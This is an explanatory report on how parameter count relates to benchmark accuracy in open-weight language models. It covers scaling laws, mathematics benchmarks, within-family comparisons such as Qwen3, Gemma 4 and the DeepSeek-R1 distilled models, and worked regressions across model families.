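# Does benchmark accuracy track parameter count in open-weight language models?

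## What do parameter count and benchmark accuracy measure?

Larger language models usually score higher on mathematics benchmarks than smaller ones. But *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) reports a score of 94.3 on a 2026 mathematics competition for a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 94.2 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion.

### Models and their sizes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. It calculates the probabilities using numerical weights learned in training. The number of weights is the model's parameter count, written N and usually given in billions; a 3B model has about three billion. Developers of closed models rarely publish N, so most of what is known about how parameter count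 relates to benchmark accuracy comes from open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. An MoE model's size can therefore be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, the ones it uses for a single token. The name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gives both counts, 397 billion total and 17 billion active. The 671 billion figure for DeepSeek V3.2 is its total parameter count.

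Developers often release a family of models, such as Qwen3 or Gemma 4, in several sizes that share data and methods. Models in the same family differ mainly in size, whereas almost everything varies between families.

Pretraining runs the network over large amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Post-training continues training the base model on worked examples or with a reward for good answers. A reasoning-tuned model has had post-training that leads it to write long working before its answer. Xu and colleagues made the 3B model above by post-training an existing base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, without adding any parameters.

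### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. The mathematics benchmarks here range from grade-school to olympiad problems, and all of them score only the final answer.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, on which even the largest models of the time did poorly. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024). *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. It is split into 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing (*Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, 2022). In *Let's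 Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) drew a representative sample of 500 test problems, now called MATH-500, and their best model solved 78% of them.

Some benchmarks use problems from annual mathematics contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two papers a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is usually harder for models. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the benchmark version of HMMT's February 2026 round, which has 33 problems in algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry and leaves out those that ask for a proof or a construction. Because these contests are held every year, models can be tested on problems newer than their training data. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models this way on 162 problems from seven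 2025 contests, and confirmed that contamination (benchmark problems or close copies in the training data) had affected older benchmarks.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced IMO-AnswerBench, which tests models at the next level up, that of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It has 400 problems from past olympiads, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. To make memorised solutions less useful, they reworded problems, changed their numbers or added irrelevant detail, and every model did worse on the altered versions. Answers can take many equivalent forms, so a language model marks them. It agreed with human markers on 791 of 800 solutions.

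GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Answering them requires a good deal of scientific knowledge, and random guessing scores about 25%.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. In 2025, Luong and colleagues already described GSM8K, MATH and AIME as approaching saturation. In scores that Xu and colleagues compiled in June 2026, six open-weight models with between 120B and 1T total parameters ranged from 89.8 to 95.8 on AIME 2026, a difference of less than two problems out of 30. The same six ranged from 66.3 to 82.5 on IMO-AnswerBench. AIME is still useful for comparing small models, but it now shows little difference between large ones. HMMT 2025 is nearly saturated as well, with a best score of 97.9. On GPQA Diamond, the leading models had passed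 90, though models of 3B to 14B still ranged from 42 to 82.

Most of these scores are pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so scores vary between runs, and testers often average many runs. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 runs on the contests and 16 on IMO-AnswerBench. Averaging allows a 30-problem exam to yield 94.3, when the nearest possible scores from a single run are 93.3 and 96.7. It reduces the variation between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. If we treat the 30 problems as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score near 94 has a standard error of up to about 4 points. The gap between 94.3 and 94.2 is therefore too small to show which model is better, though it is puzzling that the two models score so close together.

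### Loss and the pretraining scaling law

The best-established link between model size and performance is with pretraining loss rather than benchmark accuracy. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model's overall loss is the average over many positions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

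Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law in N, provided that data are plentiful. Each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to size and data together:

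L = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Here L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable; its estimated value is 1.69. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The constants a (406.4) and b (410.7) set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α (0.34) and β (0.28) set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

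Two models of the time show how the terms trade off. Gopher had 280B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with the same computing budget, had 70B parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss with a quarter of the parameters because Gopher's shortage of data outweighs its advantage in size. Even the loss therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as on N. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

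Based on their fits, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending a tenfold increase in computing budget on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a little over three times each. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, review the causes later work found for this disagreement, including the tuning of the smallest models and whether N should include the embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns tokens into vectors.

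Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the formula has mostly held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the published constants fit the data too poorly to be the best estimates, and estimated the constant *a* at 482, with a standard error of about 125. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still confirmed the advice on balancing model size against training data. In *Skaling* (2026), the formula accounts for at least 99% of the variation in loss on several full sets of training runs.

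Each such fit applies to only one training recipe, because the constants change with the training text and the tokenizer. Pretraining losses also aren't comparable across model families, because each loss is an average over different text.

### Why accuracy need not follow the loss

Benchmark accuracy usually falls between the chance rate, which is the score expected from guessing, and 100%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy on several benchmarks follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. For multiple-choice tests, they subtract the chance rate from the score and divide by one minus the chance rate, so that guessing counts as zero. SmolLM3, a 3B model, scored 41.7% on GPQA Diamond, where the chance rate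 is 25%, so its rescaled score is about 22%.

Accuracy can also jump while the loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could foresee it by extending the trend of the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many such jumps to the marking. Suppose that an answer takes k tokens, that all of them must be right, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

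accuracy ≈ p^k

With k = 20, a p of 0.8 gives an accuracy of about 1%, 0.9 gives 12% and 0.99 gives 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply at the largest sizes. When they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs instead, scores improved smoothly with size. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they concede is a strong assumption. A model that writes long working can also correct an early mistake, so the formula can't be used to predict an AIME score, but it shows how a steady gain per token can look like a sudden gain in ability.

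Right-or-wrong marking does not explain everything, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same data and tracked their scores during training. On GSM8K, all three scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had the same threshold, even when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong. Models of different sizes scored similarly when they had the same loss. Within a single training recipe, more parameters therefore seem to help mainly by lowering the loss.

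Researchers disagree about how predictably accuracy improves as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, accuracy was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or fell as loss improved. Krajewski and colleagues are more hopeful. They trained models of up to 17B parameters with a fixed data mixture and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, then used the smaller runs to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. Their average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and their largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tasks and partly from how tightly the experimenters control the training recipe. Comparisons of open-weight models from different developers lack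 that control.

Post-training further weakens the link between parameter count and accuracy, because it changes accuracy without changing N. Pretraining loss does not fully determine how well a model does after post-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared small models after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks and found pairs with similar pretraining loss but different accuracy, as well as cases where the model with the lower loss did worse. Accuracy can differ greatly between models of the same size. SmolLM3 scored 41.0 on AIME 2026, 53 points below the other 3B model in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Since the two are the same size, parameter count does not explain the gap, though some of it may come from their different base models rather than from post-training. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing a post-trained 1.5B model with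 its own base model, and reports a large gain across several kinds of reasoning.

### Reading a plot of accuracy against size

Plots of accuracy against size usually put N on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. One reason is that loss follows a power law in Kaplan and colleagues' fit, so going from 1B to 2B parameters cuts the loss by the same proportion as going from 100B to 200B, though the second step adds a hundred times as many parameters. A logarithmic axis also makes small models easier to tell apart. On a linear axis running to 671B, a 3B model and a 12B model would both sit in the first 2% of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 3B to 671B, they would be two doublings apart, or about a quarter of the width.

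A correlation coefficient summarizes such a plot as a number between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The Pearson coefficient measures how close the points are to a straight line, while the Spearman coefficient measures how consistently one quantity rises, or consistently falls, as the other rises. Du and colleagues report a Spearman coefficient of −0.975 and a Pearson coefficient of −0.874 for loss and GSM8K accuracy. Accuracy almost always rose as the loss fell, but the points don't form a straight line because accuracy was flat before the threshold.

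R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fitted line accounts for, from 0 to 1. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the scores' squared distances from the line to the sum of their squared distances from their average. For a straight line with one predictor, R² is the square of the Pearson coefficient, so a line fitted to the GSM8K points would have an R² of about 0.76.

R² depends on which models are in the sample. Models from 1B to 1T parameters will give a higher R² than models from 100B to 1T, even if the slope of the line and the scatter around it are the same. R² also doesn't show whether more parameters cause higher accuracy. If the larger models in a sample also had more training data or better post-training, the slope of a line fitted to parameter count alone will include the effects of those differences.

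## Does accuracy rise with size inside one model family?

Comparing models within one family is the fairest available test of parameter count, because size is the main difference between them. In the recent families below, accuracy almost always rises with size, but unevenly. On contest mathematics, doubling the parameter count often adds ten points or more among the smaller models, but usually only a few among the larger ones.

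### Qwen3

The dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family suit this test because they form "a smooth continuum of sizes" (*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for all six. The table's first two score columns are for the base models. The next three are for the finished models when they write out long reasoning before answering, and the last is for the same models without that reasoning. The AIME scores are averages over 64 attempts at each problem.

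| Model | GSM8K (base) | MATH (base) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025, no long working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.6 | 32.4 | 77.6 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.7B | 75.4 | 43.5 | 93.4 | 48.3 | 36.8 | 9.8 |
| 4B | 87.8 | 54.1 | 97.0 | 73.8 | 65.6 | 19.1 |
| 8B | 89.8 | 60.8 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 20.9 |
| 14B | 92.5 | 62.0 | 96.8 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 23.3 |
| 32B | 93.4 | 61.6 | 97.2 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 20.2 |
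| Gain per doubling, 0.6B to 4B | 10.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 23.1 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Gain per doubling, 4B to 32B | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The gain per doubling is the difference in score divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the size ratio. There are about 2.7 doublings from 0.6B to 4B and exactly three from 4B to 32B.

In every column, accuracy rises steeply up to 4B and slowly after that. An average over the whole range would be misleading. On AIME 2025 it is 10.1 points per doubling, far below the gain among the small models and far above the gain among the large ones. In a few cases, a smaller model scores slightly higher than a larger one. The 14B base model beats the 32B one by 0.4 points on MATH, and the 8B model has the best MATH-500 score of the six. I would not read much into the MATH-500 result, since the 8B, 14B and 32B models are within three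 problems of each other out of 500.

### Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4

Two families from 2026 show the same pattern on newer contests. The Qwen3.5 scores below are for the February 2025 round of HMMT and come from the model cards (the documentation released with the weights) that Alibaba's Qwen team wrote for the 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B models. The Gemma 4 scores are for AIME 2026 and come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card. All the models in the table are dense.

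| Model | Parameters | Benchmark | Score | Gain per doubling from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | HMMT Feb 2025 | 22.9 | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | HMMT Feb 2025 | 74.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | HMMT Feb 2025 | 83.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | HMMT Feb 2025 | 92.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B | AIME 2026 | 37.5 | |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B | AIME 2026 | 42.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | AIME 2026 | 77.5 | 24.8 |
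| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7B | AIME 2026 | 89.2 | 8.6 |

In Qwen3.5, doubling the parameter count from 2B to 4B more than triples the score. The increase is even larger on the November 2025 round of HMMT, from 19.6 to 76.8, so it does not come from one lucky set of problems. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, also found the biggest step between 2B and 4B. On its general index, which covers much more than mathematics, the 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B models scored 9, 16, 27 and 32.

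In Gemma 4, the steepest rise in accuracy comes later, between E4B and 12B. This fits the S-shaped curve that Krajewski and colleagues found for accuracy against training compute, with the steep part at a different size for each family and test. The gain per doubling measured in one family is therefore a poor predictor of the gain in another.

The Gemma figures also depend on which parameters are counted. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for effective parameters, which leave out large embedding tables that the model uses only for quick lookups. With those tables included, E2B has 5.1B parameters and E4B has 8B, and the gain from E4B to 12B rises from 25 points per doubling to 60.

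### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

Developers often post-train the different sizes in a family differently, but an older set of models avoids this problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models alongside its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company made them by training four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the same 800,000 samples, which it had generated with DeepSeek-R1. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. The six models received no reinforcement learning (training by reward) afterwards.

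The AIME 2025 column comes from later tests by Yang and colleagues, who did not include the 7B model. The other scores are DeepSeek's own.

| Starting model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.5B | 28.9 | 22.8 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen | 7B | 55.5 | – | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama | 8B | 50.4 | 27.8 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen | 14B | 69.7 | 44.5 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
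| Qwen | 32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama | 70B | 70.0 | 56.3 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

Among the four Qwen-based models, accuracy rises with size on every test. On AIME 2024, the gain per doubling in size is 12.0 points from 1.5B to 7B, 14.2 from 7B to 14B and 2.4 from 14B to 32B. The two Llama-based models gain 6.3 points per doubling between 8B and 70B on the same test.

Accuracy does not consistently rise with size across the two groups. On AIME 2024, the 70B Llama-based model scores 2.6 points below the 32B Qwen-based one, despite having more than twice the parameters. But that gap is smaller than one problem out of 30, and the 70B model leads by 6.7 points on AIME 2025. It also leads on AIME 2024, by 86.7 to 83.3, when DeepSeek takes the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Single runs are noisier still. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60.0 to 80.0 for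 repeated runs of one of these distilled models on AIME 2024. The safest conclusion is that the two models are about equally good at contest mathematics.

Given the difference in size, even a tie needs explaining, and the most likely explanation is that the two models started from different base models. Yang and colleagues measured 20.5% on MATH for the Llama-3-8B base model and 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek may have used different versions, but the gap is very large. After training on DeepSeek's samples, the 7B Qwen-based model still led the 8B Llama-based one by about 5 points on AIME 2024 and 4 on MATH-500. The shared post-training seems to have made up for much, but not all, of the Llama model's weaker start.

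DeepSeek saw a similar pattern in its reinforcement learning experiments. Early attempts on a 7B dense model and a 16B MoE model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models of 32B and above improved substantially. DeepSeek-AI concluded that the method depends heavily on model capacity. Yet the same paper describes a successful run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Capacity therefore cannot be the only factor, and what a model learned in pretraining probably matters too.

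### Why the gains shrink at the top

One reason is the ceiling. A model that already scores 92% can gain at most 8 points, however much better it becomes. Log-odds correct for this. If p is the share of problems solved, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. The three largest models in the Qwen3.5 table, at 4B, 9B and 27B parameters, score 74.0, 83.2 and 92.0. The gain per doubling of size falls from 7.9 to 5.6 in percentage points, but in log-odds, where the scores are 1.05, 1.60 and 2.44, it rises from 0.47 to 0.53. The 27B model makes fewer than half as many errors as the 9B model, although its score is only 8.8 points higher. The November round gives a similar result, with log-odds gains of 0.33 and 0.38 per doubling.

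Log-odds magnify noise close to 100%, because one or two problems can move them a long way, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. A harder benchmark, where one exists, is a better way to compare models that score this high. The two largest Gemma 4 models, the 31B and an MoE model with 25.2B total parameters, score 89.2% and 88.3% on AIME 2026. All of the AIME scores on the model card are multiples of 1/120, which would fit four runs of a 30-problem exam. If so, the two models differ by one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Google DeepMind reports 19.5% for the 31B model and 8.7% for the MoE model.

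However, the ceiling cannot explain the flattening in Qwen3. Even in log-odds, its gain on AIME 2025 per doubling of parameter count falls from 0.87 below 4B to 0.11 above 4B. Without long working, the 4B and 32B models score 19.1 and 20.2 on the same exam, both far below the ceiling.

The pretraining scaling law would predict some flattening. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss that depends on size shrinks by about a fifth with each doubling of parameter count, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before. With their exponent, the average reduction per doubling between 4B and 32B is about half of that between 0.6B and 4B. This is only a rough guide because the exponent comes from a different training recipe. On AIME 2025, the average gain per doubling fell much further between the same two ranges, to about an eighth.

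Differences in post-training probably account for a good part of the rest. Yang and colleagues gave the full four-stage post-training only to the 32B model and a larger MoE model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and distilled the five smaller dense models from those two. A student that copies its teacher well will score close to it, so distillation itself narrows the gap between sizes.

In one of their experiments, the same partly distilled 8B model reached 55.5 on AIME 2025 after reinforcement learning and 65.5 after more distillation. The released 8B model is less than 6 points behind the 32B, but the version with reinforcement learning would have been about 17 points behind. The comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement learning run covered only mathematics and code and did not use the 32B model's full pipeline.

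The later stages of that pipeline also lowered the 32B model's AIME 2024 score, from 83.8 to 81.4, as training moved on to general tasks. The researchers accepted this loss in exchange for versatility.

Accuracy rises with size between the two models that received the full post-training pipeline, as expected if unequal post-training is hiding the effect elsewhere in the family. Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 81.5 on AIME 2025, 8.6 points above the 32B model, which is more than the whole gain from 4B to 32B. Before any post-training, the larger model already leads by 71.8 to 61.6 on MATH. It uses only 22B parameters per token, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, but it suggests that the small gain from 4B to 32B understates what extra parameters can add.

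### Exceptions within one developer's models

*When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports no gain in accuracy from a more than fourfold increase in size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both scored 61% on 500 GSM8K problems, about 6% of the dataset. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The researchers call for a test on the complete benchmark.

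The larger worry is that 61% is surprisingly low. Yang and colleagues measured 68.5% and 85.4% on GSM8K for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models at 1.5B and 7B, a gain of 17 points over the same step in size. The mathematics versions are unlikely to be worse at grade-school word problems, so something in the set-up probably lowered their scores. The prompt is one possible cause, since asking for step-by-step working raised accuracy from 58.5% to 68.5% in another of Sahoo and colleagues' tests. The result is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of size.

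One exception is Inkling-Small, an MoE model with 276B total and 12B active parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes it as comparable to the company's earlier Inkling, which has 975B total and 41B active. Inkling-Small scores 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 29.7% for Inkling, and leads at every level of reasoning effort. Inkling is still better on knowledge and factual accuracy, and it scores 23.7% against Inkling-Small's 15.5% on a test of banking tasks. These results come from general reasoning and agent tests rather than mathematics contests.

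The two models differ in much more than size. Inkling-Small was trained later, with a different mix of pretraining data and an improved recipe. Its developers used Inkling as a teacher for part of the post-training, then added two weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A new 975B-parameter Inkling with the same improvements might well beat Inkling-Small, so the comparison is better evidence about the later recipe than about the effect of parameter count.

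Comparisons across sizes should also hold reasoning effort fixed. On a different general index in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8 27B scores from 262 to 303 depending on its reasoning setting, a range of 41 points. Going from a 7B model to a 36B MoE model in the K2 Horizon family adds only 18 points.

The Qwen model cards help separate the effect of a newer release from the effect of size. On HMMT February 2025, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B scores 57.5 and Qwen3.5-4B scores 74.0, a gain of 16.5 points with no change in size. Qwen3.5-4B also roughly matches an earlier Qwen model with 80B total parameters, which scores 73.7, but those two models differ in both release and size. Within Qwen3.5, going from 4B to 9B adds 9.2 points.

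On the November round, the new 4B model scores 7.2 points higher than the old 4B, and the new 9B scores 6.1 points higher than the new 4B. The older 80B model also beats the new 4B, by 81.2 to 76.8. Contamination could explain part of the improvement between releases, since both contests took place before Qwen3.5 came out. Whatever the cause, larger models improved too. On the February round, Qwen reports 94.8 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest open-weight model in the family, which is nearly 21 points above the new 4B.

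## How much of accuracy does size explain across families?

Models from different developers differ in training data, post-training and age as well as size, so parameter count should explain less of the variation in their accuracy than it does within one family. How much less depends heavily on which models are compared. Size accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores on olympiad problems in a sample of 20 recent reasoning models, but almost none of the variation in a panel of nine older and more varied models.

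### A regression on olympiad problems

Xu and colleagues list IMO-AnswerBench scores for 20 open-weight models besides their own VibeThinker-3B. The regression below, calculated for this report from those scores, uses total parameters and counts Kimi K2.5's "1T" as 1,000B. The last two columns give the score on the fitted line at each size and the actual score's distance from it.

| Model | Total parameters | Score | Line | Miss |
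|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 28.7 | 45.9 | −17.2 |
| Hunyuan-4B-Instruct | 4B | 39.6 | 47.6 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4B | 51.6 | 47.6 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 48.7 | 47.6 | +1.1 |
| Olmo-3-Think | 7B | 49.4 | 51.0 | −1.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | 7B | 53.9 | 51.0 | +2.9 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7B | 60.6 | 51.0 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 54.9 | 54.2 | +0.7 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 46.2 | 55.1 | −8.9 |
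| Ministral-3-Reasoning-2512 | 14B | 63.4 | 55.1 | +8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 61.9 | 57.2 | +4.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30B | 70.4 | 59.7 | +10.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 75.6 | 68.0 | +7.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 229B | 66.3 | 71.8 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 235B | 70.5 | 72.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 80.9 | 75.1 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 671B | 60.8 | 78.3 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 78.3 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
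| GLM-5 | 744B | 82.5 | 78.9 | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 81.8 | 80.7 | +1.1 |

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions, and y the score. Their averages, x̄ and ȳ, are 1.595 and 61.3. The least-squares line is the one with the smallest sum of squared misses, and its slope is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 216.8 / 15.73 = 13.8

The line passes through the point of averages, so its intercept is 61.3 − 13.8 × 1.595, or 39.3. With N in billions,

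score ≈ 39.3 + 13.8 × log₁₀(N)

A tenfold increase in size goes with 13.8 more points, and a doubling with 4.1. The squared errors add up to 1,210 and the squared distances of the scores from their average to 4,197, so R² is 1 − 1,210/4,197, or 0.71. The typical error is the square root of 1,210/18, or 8.2 points, where 18 is the number of models minus the two fitted constants. If we treat the models as independent draws from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 9.4 to 18.1 points.

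Accuracy clearly rises with parameter count in this sample, but size leaves much of the variation unexplained. DeepSeek R1 0528 and DeepSeek V3.2 have the same number of parameters but score 17.5 points apart. On the fitted line, a difference that large corresponds to a nearly twentyfold difference in size.

A straight line also simplifies the trend. In separate fits, accuracy rises 27.9 points per tenfold increase in parameter count for the 12 models up to 30B, but only 7.2 points for the eight models from 120B up. The second slope has a standard error of 9.7, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Gains flattened similarly within the Qwen3 family.

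### What one exception does to the fit

The fitted line predicts a score of 45.9 for a 3B-parameter model. VibeThinker-3B, which owes its score to post-training, reached 76.4, which is 30.5 points higher. This is well above the range of 28 to 64 in which about 95% of new 3B models should score, allowing for both the scatter around the line and the uncertainty in the line itself.

A model's effective size is the parameter count at which the line reaches its score. For VibeThinker-3B,

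log₁₀(N) = (76.4 − 39.3) / 13.8 = 2.69

which gives an N of about 490B, more than 160 times the actual size. This figure is very rough. A typical miss of 8.2 points corresponds to a factor of about four in size, so anything from about 125B to 1.9T would be within one typical miss.

Adding VibeThinker-3B to the sample lowers the slope to 11.9 and R² to 0.54, and raises the typical miss to 10.3 points. The effect is even larger among the 12 models with up to 30B parameters, where R² is 0.61 without VibeThinker-3B and 0.18 with it. An R² from a sample this small depends on how many exceptions like VibeThinker-3B it happens to include, and 20 models are too few to show how common they are.

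Another problem is that Xu and colleagues picked the models as comparisons for their own, not as a representative sample. They left out Qwen3.5-27B, for example, which scored 92.0 on HMMT February 2025, higher than the 90.2 they list for DeepSeek V3.2 on HMMT 2025. If the 27B model did similarly well on IMO-AnswerBench, it would lie far above the line and lower the R².

The scores also come from different test setups. Xu and colleagues ran their own model with no limit on answer length beyond the model's maximum, but took the other scores from developers' reports, public leaderboards and official records. In their tables, Qwen3.5-4B beats the older Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 18.3 points on HMMT 2025 but trails it by 2.9 on IMO-AnswerBench. The benchmarks may test different skills, but differences in prompts, length limits or marking could also produce such a reversal.

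### Why nine models cannot settle the question

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), a study of how reliably researchers can classify models' reasoning errors, reports a much weaker relationship between size and accuracy. Beesetty tested 12 models in eleven languages on 22 grade-school word problems built from eight templates, with at most 198 answers per model. Among the nine open-weight models, which were run locally, there was almost no correlation between parameter count and accuracy (r = 0.025, p = 0.95). Phi4-reasoning, a 14B reasoning-tuned model, solved 54.04% of the problems, while Yi-34B, a general model, solved 6.91%.

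It would be easy to read this as evidence that size doesn't matter. But a correlation from nine models is extremely imprecise. The usual way to find its margin of error is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has an approximately normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With n = 9, the standard error is 0.408. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.775 to 0.825, and converting back gives correlations from about −0.65 to +0.68. The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive relationship, a strong negative one, or none. For the 20-model regression, r is 0.84 and the same method gives an interval from 0.64 to 0.94, so the two results even overlap slightly.

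Each model supplies only one point on the plot, so the 2,316 graded answers in the full 12-model study make each model's accuracy more precise but do not narrow the interval. A study would need almost 100 models to estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.2 either way. With nine models, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time.

The correlation also depends on whether size is measured on a raw or logarithmic scale. Raw parameter counts, with Phi-3.5 at 3.8B and Mixtral-8x7B at 46.7B, reproduce Beesetty's r from the accuracies in the paper. Taking logarithms of the same sizes raises r to 0.23 and gives a slope of 13.0 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 13.8 in the IMO-AnswerBench regression. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the 95% interval for the 13.0 slope runs from about −36 to +62 points. Still, the panel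 provides no evidence that the true slope is zero rather than 13.8.

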